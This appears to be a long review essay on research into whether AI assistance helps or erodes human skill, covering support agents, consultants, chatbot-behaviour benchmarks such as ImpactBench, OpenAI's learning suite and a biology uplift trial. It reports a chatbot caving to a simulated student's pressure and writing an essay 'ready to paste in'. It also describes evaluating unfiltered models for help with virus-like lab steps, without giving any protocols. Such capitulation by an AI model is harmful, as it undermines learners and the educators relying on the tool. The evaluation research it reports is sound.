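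*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. In late 2020 and early 2021, the software company they worked for gradually introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. It suggested replies during chats and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore what it offered. Its developers had trained it on past chats, labelling those of top performers so that its suggestions would resemble those agents' work.

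Agents with the assistant resolved about 2.5 chats an hour, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7. That difference overstates the benefit, because the agents who got the assistant were resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it. The researchers therefore compared each agent's change with the change among colleagues over the same months, and allowed for time in the job. They found a gain of 0.3 chats an hour, or 15 per cent. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 per cent. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

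New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 chats an hour within two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. The assisted agents may have learned faster, or they may just have been following good suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the term "learning curve" for this reason.

A later randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba shows that the benefit also depends on the measure used. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an AI assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These agents handled several chats at once, and those who used the AI spent longer away from each one. The experiment compared agents with and without access to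 the assistant, so it does not show how well agents could work after losing it.

### When the assistant broke down

The assistant in the first study sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. The share of chats without suggestions jumped from the usual 30–40 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

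An outage is a natural test of learning because agents suddenly have to work without the AI, at a time that neither they nor their managers chose. If they had only been passing on its suggestions, their speed should return to its pre-AI level. If they had learned something, they should still be faster than that, and if they had lost skill, they should be slower.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during outages of the AI assistant, agents still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. The improvement was slight after one month with the assistant and clearer after three. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Agents decided for themselves how closely to follow the suggestions, so other differences between them could explain this.

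The size of the improvement is hard to believe, though. Chats were an estimated 15 to 25 per cent shorter during outages than before the AI arrived, but only 10 to 15 per cent shorter while the AI was working. Taken literally, this would mean that agents worked faster without the assistant. But the estimates are noisy, and the researchers suspect that agents were dealing with different kinds of chats during outages. For instance, agents may have been hurrying if the system tended to fail at busy times. Some outages also affected only some agents, so a few of the analysed chats may still have had AI suggestions.

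Speed is also the only outcome measured here. The researchers had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, and a chat can be short because the agent gave up. Experience may also explain part of the improvement, since agents without AI got much faster over their first months too. The researchers adjusted for time in the job in their main analysis, but any remaining effect of experience would make the AI's benefit seem to grow over time. Staff turnover could have a similar effect if agents who improved slowly left sooner.

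Other biases could hide learning. Agents who expect suggestions may need time to adjust when the suggestions stop. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, notes that a drop in performance right after people lose access to AI may reflect motivation or adaptation to the new conditions.

The outages therefore make it unlikely that agents lost much speed over those first months, and suggest that they learned something. The outages usually lasted only hours, so they do not measure whether agents retained what they learned.

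### Consultants doing data science

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested people on work outside their own field. In spring 2024, they randomly assigned 986 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) consultants to two groups. One received training in ChatGPT (GPT-4) and used it for data science tasks. The other received training in Google and programming question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow. More than 60 per cent of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics.

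Each consultant got two of three 90-minute tasks: cleaning and combining two data sets in Python, answering questions about statistics and machine learning, and building a model to predict football results. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help but would get them wrong by itself. They compared the consultants' results with those of 44 BCG data scientists who worked without AI.

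| Average score relative to data scientists | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 points | −14 points | +49 |
| Statistics | −32 points | −12 points | +20 |
| Prediction | −43 points | −26 points | +17 |

Afterwards, without ChatGPT, everyone answered five technical questions, such as how to filter rows in Python and how likely three coin tosses are to give three heads. The ChatGPT group did no better than the other group. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it.

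The conclusion that the consultants retained little or no knowledge goes further than the test allows. The comparison group had spent its time learning from websites, so the two groups may have learned the same amount. Neither group took a test of the same knowledge beforehand, so the results don't show whether either improved. Five questions are also a crude measure. A consultant could have become better at cleaning data without being able to answer any of them, and nobody had to do a second coding task alone.

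Only 487 of the 986 consultants finished both tasks, and those with ChatGPT were more likely to submit the coding task (167 people against 133). If consultants without ChatGPT gave up when they struggled, those who remained were unusually able, which could have hidden a small learning effect.

The ChatGPT group did come to overestimate the tool. After the tasks, its members put ChatGPT's chance of solving problems it could not solve 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did.

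#### Writing with AI, then without it

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues ran four experiments in which more than 3,500 people did common office writing tasks, such as emails, Facebook posts and performance reviews. Braun (2025) reports in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* that some people used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a different one without it, while others did both without it. In *Research*, an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers report that AI improved the first piece of work. When people then worked without AI, their motivation fell by an average of 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. Both stayed fairly steady among people who never used AI.

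Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025) reports that people who had used AI on the first task did no better on the second, and sometimes slightly worse. This is weak evidence about skill, since writing one email with ChatGPT is unlikely to make anyone better at a different kind of writing. The change in motivation is more informative, but people rated their own motivation minutes after using the AI, so the effect may not last through a working day.

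In an experiment in Argentina, some of the benefit of using AI remained when people worked without it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 1,174 adults worked out what was wrong at an imaginary business and wrote to their boss with a solution. Access to an AI assistant raised scores by 1.24 SD among less educated people and 0.83 SD among more educated people. Everyone then answered questions without AI, and those who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't. Among less educated people, those who had used AI did 0.17 SD better. But the questions were about the business problem they had just worked on, so the result shows better understanding of that problem rather than an ability to solve new ones.

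### Why the agents may have learned more

| | Call centre | Consultants | Writing experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with AI | Up to several months of customer chats | Two 90-minute tasks | One task |
| Work without AI | More customer chats | Five technical questions | A different writing task |
| Result | Faster than before having AI | No clear difference between groups | No better, and less motivated |

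Repetition is the simplest explanation for the difference. Agents handled similar problems every day, yet after one month with the AI they still showed little improvement during outages. If the researchers had tested them after an afternoon, as Wiles and colleagues tested the consultants, they might have found no improvement either.

Tsipursky suggests that it matters what people have to do with the advice. An agent who adapts a suggested reply sees how the customer responds and can use what worked in the next chat, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice. He presents this as a hypothesis, since no study has compared the two situations. The hypothesis explains the consultants' results less well, because they could not simply copy answers that ChatGPT alone got wrong, and they could run their code to see whether it worked.

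The consultants were also much further from their usual work than the call-centre agents were. The agents knew the kind of conversation they were having, so they could easily reuse a better way to phrase a question, whereas someone who cannot read Python may get a program working without understanding why. But familiarity isn't enough, because the programmers who learned less about a new library with AI already knew Python. Inexperience doesn't prevent learning either, since the newest agents gained most from the assistant, at least while they had it.

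Part of the difference may come from the tests. Agents did their normal job, while consultants answered general questions that only partly matched their tasks. To separate these explanations, researchers could give consultants a similar data task every week for three months, randomly assign some to use AI, and then have everyone do another task without it.

### When augmentation is enough

An employer can reasonably value augmentation without learning when the work is occasional, the AI is reliably available and someone can check the result. A consultant who needs to clean a dataset once a year may have little reason to learn Python. Employers can also reasonably value it where staff soon leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one industry estimate that 60 per cent of contact-centre agents leave each year.

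If the AI does better alone, an employer also needs a reason to keep a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the weaker standard where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. BCG's tasks in 2024 needed a person because GPT-4 could not finish them alone. A current model could probably do the coding task by itself, leaving the consultant to add value mainly by choosing the right question and checking the answer.

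Checking the AI's work is the hardest condition to meet when workers are outside their field. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, recommends using AI to extend what staff can do, but warns that they may not know enough to notice its mistakes. Wiles and colleagues suggest that teams include someone with a deep understanding of data science.

Outages alone are often a weak reason to insist that workers keep their unassisted skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker who never uses AI handles 16 cases a day. With AI, she handles 20, but her own skill fades until she can manage only 14 on days when the AI fails. Her average is still higher with AI unless it fails on more than two days in three. Hospitals have more reason to protect doctors' unassisted skill, because missing a growth in a colonoscopy is more dangerous than handling one case fewer.

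#### Paying to keep skills

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an employer who can keep workers involved in tasks that AI could do. This slows the work now but preserves skill for when the AI fails. In the model, workers learn both from seeing the AI's work and from doing the job when it is unavailable. If the AI works with probability π, the largest share of the gap between a worker's skill and the benchmark that can close in one period is:

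share of gap closed = φ × π × (1 − π)

φ sets the overall speed of learning. The share is 0.09φ with an AI that works 90 per cent of the time and about 0.01φ with one that works 99 per cent of the time, so learning is nine times slower with the more reliable AI. Employers with more reliable AI therefore have to involve workers more to maintain their skill, although they need that skill less often. This follows from the model's assumption that people need failures to practise on. An employer could also schedule practice without waiting for the AI to fail.

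Employers and workers may disagree about whether this is worth paying for. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an "augmentation trap" that the researchers Caosun and Aral identified, in which AI raises output but leaves workers worse off over their careers than if they had never had it. This can happen when the employer plans less far ahead than the worker, or ignores what the worker's skill would be worth to her elsewhere. Output rises whether or not workers are in the trap, so an employer who tracks only output won't detect it, but one who also regularly assesses workers without AI will.

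Lost skill can also make it hard to stop using AI. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy more successful colleagues and whose own skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. In the model, a period of low prices can lead a whole group to adopt AI and lose skill. When the price returns to its old level, the group may keep using AI because its members can no longer do the work as well alone. Lambiotte did not fit the model to a real workplace, but it gives employers a reason to consider the cost of retraining staff if a cheap tool becomes expensive.

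## Scoring conversations for their effect on learning: ImpactBench and OpenAI's measurement suite

An employer can find out whether staff are losing skill by testing them without AI every few months. AI developers have less time because they often replace a model within months, so a trial that tests people after a long delay may finish after the model is out of date. Developers therefore want a measure they can apply quickly to a new model by scoring how it talks to users. They could use it to choose between two versions of a tutor, or as evidence when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

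Scores like this measure learning indirectly. Anyone using them has to assume, for example, that a chatbot that asks questions before answering makes students do more of the thinking, and that students who think more will later do better without the chatbot. Doctors similarly judge colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate instead of waiting years to count cancers, and they can trust that rate because researchers checked it against later cancers. Researchers have not yet published such a check for ImpactBench or OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, two scoring systems that appeared in 2026.

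### From an expert's definition to a score

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) sets out 809 criteria for how a chatbot should treat its users, covering subjects such as mental health, privacy, law and learning. Some criteria came from experts who answered an open call, and others from existing benchmarks (standard sets of tests for AI models).

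Every criterion goes through the same steps. The expert who proposes it has to define the behaviour, cite evidence that it matters and give examples of replies that do and do not show it. An AI model then drafts a version that someone could check by reading a conversation, and the researchers review the draft. In the paper's main example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course, and the chatbot should invite her to weigh them against her own interests and priorities. This example concerns a decision about learning rather than a piece of schoolwork.

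Next, another model writes three situations in which the behaviour could occur, each with a teenage and an adult version. The learner might be at secondary school in one and in adult education in the other. Each situation also includes a hidden aim, to make the chatbot fail, and a few planned moves called anchors, such as the learner stressing in the third message that enrolment closes soon.

Claude Sonnet 5, a model made by Anthropic, plays the learner. It responds to what the chatbot writes, makes typos and keeps pressing for a direct recommendation for up to six exchanges. The chatbot receives only the learner's messages, not the hidden aim.

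A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then reads the whole conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. If the chatbot only wrote a comparison of the two courses, the judge should answer no, because the chatbot did the weighing itself. To get a yes, the chatbot would have to ask the learner to do some of the weighing, perhaps by asking which kind of work she enjoys.

The judge's instructions leave out whether the behaviour is good or bad, and a computer program takes that into account afterwards. The chatbot passes a *positive criterion*, which describes a helpful behaviour, if the behaviour appears, and passes a *negative criterion*, which describes a harmful behaviour, if it is absent. A higher pass rate is therefore better for both kinds. If a chatbot asks a student two good questions about her essay and then writes the essay for her, it would pass a positive criterion about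 asking guiding questions and fail a negative one about doing the student's work.

There are 460 positive and 349 negative criteria. The researchers tested ten models on six versions of each, which makes 809 × 6 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

### The lowest scores were for learning

| Pass rate (95% interval) | Positive criteria | Negative criteria |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 68.7% (66.2–71.0) | 53.1% (50.4–55.6) |
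| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% (49.2–62.5) | 43.9% (36.9–50.8) |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% (35.3–56.5) | 16.3% (8.8–24.3) |

Of the 14 subjects, learning and skill development had the lowest pass rates on both kinds of criteria, and privacy and security had the highest. The 16.3 per cent pass rate means the chatbots showed the unwanted behaviour in about 84 per cent of the conversations that tested for it.

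In one of these conversations, a simulated university student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas. When the student pressed, it supplied the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay, which it described as "ready to paste in". It later followed one rule of academic honesty by refusing to invent references, but it had already done the work the student was meant to learn from.

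The length of the conversations helps explain why the negative scores are so low. A chatbot can fail a negative criterion because of one lapse, even if it behaves well otherwise. Suppose a chatbot avoids doing the student's work in 74 per cent of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through six replies without a lapse is 0.74^6, or about 16 per cent. Extra replies make a positive criterion easier to pass. On the same assumption, a chatbot that asks a guiding question in only 10 per cent of its replies has a 47 per cent chance of asking at least one over six replies. Real replies are not independent, and the judge has rules for weighing conflicting evidence, but the pass rates still do not show how often single replies were good or bad.

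The intervals for learning are wide, probably because few criteria cover it and results varied between them. Even so, there is little doubt that the models scored worse on learning than on privacy. For the positive criteria, it is less certain that they scored worse on learning than on agency, because those two intervals overlap. The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show, because the researchers calculated them by resampling the criteria, which leaves out the variation that would come from running the conversations or the judge again.

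Comparisons within learning rest on even less evidence. The models offered teenagers small steps to try by themselves 26.7 percentage points less often than they offered them to adults. But each age group had only 30 conversations for that criterion (three situations with each of ten models), so the difference is eight conversations. Across all the positive criteria about cognitive offloading, the models did very slightly better with teenagers.

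### Pressure for the wrong answer

The simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail, so the scores do not estimate how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use. The researchers' own reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 61 of 86 sampled conversations. In a separate test on 12 criteria, removing the general instructions to seek a failure lowered the failure rate only from 39.8 to 35.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the simulated users' planned moves still included pressure, so this test does not show how the chatbots would treat an easy-going user.

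Students may put similar pressure on chatbots when doing real schoolwork. In the Turkish trial, they often asked the unrestricted chatbot for the answer straight away. A chatbot that gives in whenever a student insists is a problem for a school, but a student who wants to learn and never asks for the finished essay might have a much better experience with it.

The tests also used models through programming interfaces, mostly without special instructions. They did not include products such as ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI built to guide students instead of just giving them answers. A low learning score shows how the underlying model behaves when nobody has told it that the user is there to learn. If an office worker asks for a finished document, the chatbot may be right to write it.

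### Experts and the model judge

The researchers asked 19 outside experts to review conversations on 18 of the 809 criteria. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3 per cent of the reviewed cases. Since a judge can agree with people by luck, the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

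Their kappa of 0.667 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in half the cases. The judge's level of agreement was therefore two thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

This is reasonable for a quick screening test, but the evidence is limited. Only 36 of the 162 reviewed conversations had more than one expert reviewer, so only those could have a true majority. If the 83.3 per cent covers just those 36, it means 30 of them, with a margin of error from about 68 to 92 per cent. These conversations also came from an earlier set of models.

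Agreement was weakest on learning. Five experts rated nine conversations as pass, borderline or fail for "scaffolded learning", meaning support that helps a learner reach an answer through their own reasoning. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 44.4 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.121, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was around 0.5 for three criteria about social behaviour. A student can follow step-by-step instructions without understanding them, and some reviewers pointed out that such instructions are not the same as support for reasoning.

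If experts cannot agree on what good support for learning looks like, we learn little from the judge's agreement with their majority. The researchers also had the judge score 240 conversations three times. It gave the same verdict every time for 90 per cent of conversations on negative criteria and 75 per cent on positive criteria. These figures measure the judge's consistency but don't show whether its verdicts are correct.

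Random mistakes by the judge can't explain the low scores for learning. They would pull every score towards 50 per cent, the share of conversations a judge would pass by guessing at random. The scores could be low because the judge saw harm where most experts would not, and one set of results suggests that this sometimes happened. Seven negative criteria concern a chatbot intruding on a user's own planning, and all ten models failed them every time, in 420 conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that the definitions and verdicts need checking before anyone blames the models.

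The judge may also have favoured its own style. GPT-5.6 Luna scored conversations by ten models, including itself, and came second overall, just behind another version of GPT-5.6. These two may be the better models, and scoring the same conversations with judges from other companies would help to settle the question. The project's funding raises less concern. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the project, according to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, but Google's two models came sixth and eighth of ten on the positive criteria.

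### No learner in the conversation

Even a perfect judge could establish only what the chatbot did, not whether a person learned from it, because the student in the 48,540 conversations was another AI model. A hint that would help a real student can get the same score as one that would confuse her. Six exchanges are also too few to show whether someone comes to depend on a chatbot over a term.

Some behaviours that the criteria reward may not help people learn. The guided tutor in the Turkish trial behaved much as the criteria require, yet its users did no better on the exam than students who had used textbooks. One criterion penalises a chatbot for giving examples that replace the user's work. But in one experiment in *Coach not crutch*, people who only saw a cover letter written by AI later wrote as well as people who had practised.

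Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they measured behaviour and not its effects, but their public website makes this easier to forget by giving each model an "AI Nutrition Label" with school-style grades. For promoting learning and skill development, GPT-5.6 Luna gets an F and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a D−. The F means that the model often did the work when a simulated user pressed it to, but a parent could easily read it as a finding that children who use the model learn nothing.

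### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI's system scores conversations with real students. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*, published in March 2026, describes the system's five parts. They are easiest to follow with the example of an invented student who uses ChatGPT for algebra homework.

A *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, finds the part of the conversation in which she is trying to learn something and labels features such as whether she corrected a mistake. A *grader* then scores that part by estimating whether she achieved her goal and whether ChatGPT followed good teaching practice. Another grader compares her conversations over several months to detect changes in her persistence or in how she plans and checks her work. She also takes established tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after this period. The fifth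 part of the suite is the written instructions that steer how ChatGPT teaches, which OpenAI can revise in response to the scores. Researchers can add exam results and attendance if a school provides them. OpenAI removes details that identify students from the data.

Using real students fixes one weakness of ImpactBench, because their questions and confusions are their own. But most of the scores still describe work done with AI help. If the algebra student's conversations improve between October and March, she may have become better at algebra or better at using ChatGPT. Persistence is just as ambiguous, since she may send 20 messages because she is determined or because she is lost. And if she gets hints from the school's chatbot and then copies the answer from another chatbot, she will look hard-working because the record leaves out the copying.

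The cognitive tests are more direct, as long as students take them without help. OpenAI plans to deliver them through ChatGPT, so researchers will have to make sure the chatbot does not assist. The tests are also so general that a student could learn a term of chemistry without any change in her memory or creativity score. Teenagers' thinking develops over a school year anyway, and people often improve at a test by taking it again. Only a comparison group that took the same tests could separate these changes from the effect of the AI.

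Automated tests can also fail for practical reasons. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), researchers ran a trial in a business course and planned to measure students' progress with skill scores from Vantage, the platform on which some of them practised. Only 37 students completed the Vantage test both before and after the course, and only 24 of them got valid scores for every skill both times, so the researchers used the students' business plans for the main analysis instead.

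### The study-mode trial

OpenAI says the idea for the suite came from a randomised trial of study mode, the version of ChatGPT that guides students with questions, checks and practice. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. The other two groups each used a different version of study mode and swapped versions between subjects. Sessions were supposed to last 40 minutes, and the researchers adjusted the results for students' scores on earlier quizzes.

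In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15 per cent higher than those without AI. In neuroscience, they scored somewhat higher, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI reports that problems setting up the tool cut into some of these students' study time.

The microeconomics result is an intention-to-treat effect, so it covers everyone who was offered study mode. Its size is hard to judge because the 15 per cent is relative and could mean a rise from 60 to 69 points or from 30 to 34.5. There were also two exams, and testing two outcomes raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck from 5 per cent to nearly 10.

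The trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether students gained from study mode's questions and hints or just from having a chatbot. It also doesn't measure retention, because the exams followed soon after the study sessions. OpenAI described the results as early, with analysis still under way, and wrote that the most important question is whether the gains last.

None of this tests the measurement suite, because the trial compared exam scores and OpenAI built the suite afterwards. To connect the suite to exam results, OpenAI would have to show that students whose study-mode conversations got higher grades from the automated system also did better in the exam than predicted from their earlier quizzes.

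### The Estonian study

The largest test of the suite is taking place in Estonia, which began AI Leap in September 2025. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* describes it as a three-year pilot. It gives students an app that does not provide direct answers. OpenAI built the app with researchers from the University of Tartu, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The target for the first year was about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, according to *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching* from Eurydice, the European Union's education information network.

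OpenAI wrote in March that researchers were studying the suite with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months, but that appears to be the number with access to the app. Slides about the programme on the website of the Eesti Kunstimuuseum (2026), the Art Museum of Estonia, put the number with access at about 20,000 and the number in the research by Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI at more than 9,000. A study of that size would still be far larger than any of the classroom trials with unassisted tests.

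When the suite came out, Axios noted in *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* that there were no long-term results. The partners still do not appear to have published any results on learning.

Size alone won't make the results convincing. According to the slides, 154 of 156 schools have joined, which leaves only two for comparison. The researchers could create a comparison group by randomly choosing which students get the app first, or which version they get. OpenAI says the validation includes a randomised trial, but does not explain in its announcement who was assigned to what.

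Uneven use will make any effect harder to detect. For *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in Estonia's newspaper for teachers, Õpetajate Leht, a participant in the programme's student scheme visited five schools between February and April and interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers. The interviewer was most surprised by the gap between schools, in some of which people did not know how to create an account. Five schools can't represent the country, though. The programme also includes a Google Gemini app, and students can presumably use other chatbots at home, so ChatGPT's records will cover only part of their AI use.

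### A company measuring its own product

A commentator in Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that the study-mode results were mixed, and that OpenAI then declared existing measures insufficient and invented its own. The commentator, who admits to being "a bit of a cynic", questions the validity of such a measure and the motives behind it.

OpenAI is right that one exam soon after studying is weak evidence of lasting ability, and it did publish its inconclusive result. The suite might also show why an AI tutor helps or harms learning. But a delayed test without AI would have shown whether the gain in microeconomics lasted, so OpenAI didn't need a new kind of score for that.

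The more serious problem is that OpenAI wants to use the suite to improve its models as well as to measure them. Suppose a grader gives higher marks when ChatGPT asks a question before explaining. OpenAI could then raise the score by adding a question to every reply, even if students find the questions tiresome and learn nothing from them. The agreement with Estonia partly limits this because, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, technology companies may not train their language models on student data. But OpenAI could still rewrite the instructions that steer ChatGPT after seeing which conversations scored well. The same risk applies to ImpactBench, since its researchers also suggest that developers use the failures it finds to train their models.

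The University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative helped create the suite and are working with OpenAI on the studies meant to validate it. This makes the project more credible, because academic partners know how people learn and risk their reputations if they overlook bad results. SCALE also publishes the review by Walker and colleagues, which found no clear evidence of long-term gains from AI tutors. But researchers who helped design a measure have some stake in its success, so their involvement isn't the same as an outside audit.

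The partnership is also close. Tartu's researchers presented their Estonian work at OpenAI's headquarters, during the first meeting of the Learning Lab, a research network the company set up. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* reports that the network's findings are meant to inform OpenAI's products as well as the wider field. It also reports that OpenAI calls the existing evidence "early and mixed", which is accurate.

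The University of Maryland's study of its own AI assistant shows that insiders can publish unwelcome findings. In Estonia, it would help most if the researchers stated their main outcomes in advance, published the results whatever they show, and let a separate team analyse the data. AI Leap has already commissioned a risk assessment from Tartu's Centre for Ethics. The assessment lists an outside provider's control of the app as one cause of risk, and recommends judging the app by whether it supports deep learning and the other goals of Estonian education. Researchers can't use conversation scores to judge that until they know what the scores predict.

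### Testing the scores against people

Both systems need evidence that higher scores predict better unassisted performance. Researchers could look for it by randomly assigning students to tutors with different scores and testing everyone without AI some weeks later. The table shows two possible outcomes, using invented numbers.

| Invented trial | Conversation score | Later test without AI, if the score is valid | Later test without AI, if it is not |
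|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 30% | 51 | 54 |
| Tutor B | 50% | 55 | 54 |
| Tutor C | 70% | 59 | 54 |
| No AI | none | 55 | 55 |

A developer could use the score to choose between tutors if the results matched the third column, but raising the score would do nothing for students if they matched the fourth. Even in the third column, where the score is valid, Tutor B is no better than ordinary study without AI, and Tutor A is worse. The conversation scores can't show this because ImpactBench can rank chatbots but has no score for a student working with a book.

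Comparing students who use the same tutor would be easier but less convincing. Li, Bianchi and colleagues found that people who explained their thinking to a chatbot tended to do better later without it, so it's plausible that conversation scores predict learning. But more able or motivated students may have better conversations anyway, and developers can't learn how to build a good tutor from a score that only identifies good students. Randomly assigning students to different tutors avoids this problem, although researchers would need to compare more than three tutors to trust the pattern.

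Some of the work could start with completed trials. The Turkish researchers have chat logs and exam results for students they randomly assigned to two chatbots. Running those logs through ImpactBench's judge or OpenAI's graders would show whether the scores match what students could later do alone. It would also test the judge on real students instead of simulated ones.

New trials don't have to take years. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, teachers ran short GCSE science trials during revision. Many students missed the final test, but a developer could still run a few such trials for each major version of a tutor and use conversation scores to evaluate the many small changes in between. The developer would have to repeat the trials regularly, because the link between the scores and learning may weaken once developers train models to score well.

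## Novices in a biology laboratory: when gaining ability is the harm

Scores for how well a chatbot teaches still need to be checked against what students can later do. Safety researchers have a similar problem with tests of biological knowledge, because a model that answers hard questions about laboratory work may still be little help to someone who has never done any. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, giving 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. In this trial, a gain in ability would be worrying because the tasks resembled steps that someone might need to make a dangerous virus.

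### Why answers to test questions are not enough

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to one of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As long as models scored below experts, developers could cite such tests as evidence that the risk was low. Once models scored higher, the tests no longer supported that argument, but they didn't show that the models were dangerous either.

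Experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice when an answer is wrong, and also needs manual skill. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, compares passing the tests to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't make anyone a good driver.

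Even when a task involves no manual work, people may not get a model's full performance out of it. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the AI alone often beat the novices using it, so novices with AI met the weaker standard of augmentation but often failed the stricter one.

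### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, low-risk materials and safety training, but no instructions for the five tasks, so participants had to work out which methods and equipment to use.

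The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The trial therefore measured what the models could do for people, not how well the companies' safeguards worked. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from. Four people in the internet group later reported using AI, far fewer than in the early pilots of the Trio programming trial.

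The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five without.

| Share of participants who succeeded | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
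| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Growing cells came closest (P = 0.059 on a one-sided test), and people with AI succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 63 per cent of those without. That difference is significant on the same lenient test, but leaving out the other 25 people weakens the comparison.

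Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. An early lead can therefore persist through the later steps without further help from the AI.

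After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86 per cent probability that AI helped at all. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it uses the data better than comparing four successes with five.

### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

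The uplift ratio for the main outcome is 0.79 (5.2 ÷ 6.6), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 17 per cent, so the AI could have made success much rarer or more than doubled it. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

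The result still makes a very large effect unlikely. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing whether the true effect lies within a limit set in advance, and give fivefold uplift as an example of a worrying level. The interval in this trial excludes 5, which is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not make the average novice five times as likely to succeed, but poor evidence that they did not double the chance.

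The average novice may also be the wrong person to study for safety. A school cares about the whole class, but one unusually able or determined person could cause an outbreak. Only nine people completed the core tasks, which is too few to show whether AI helps the most capable novices more than the rest.

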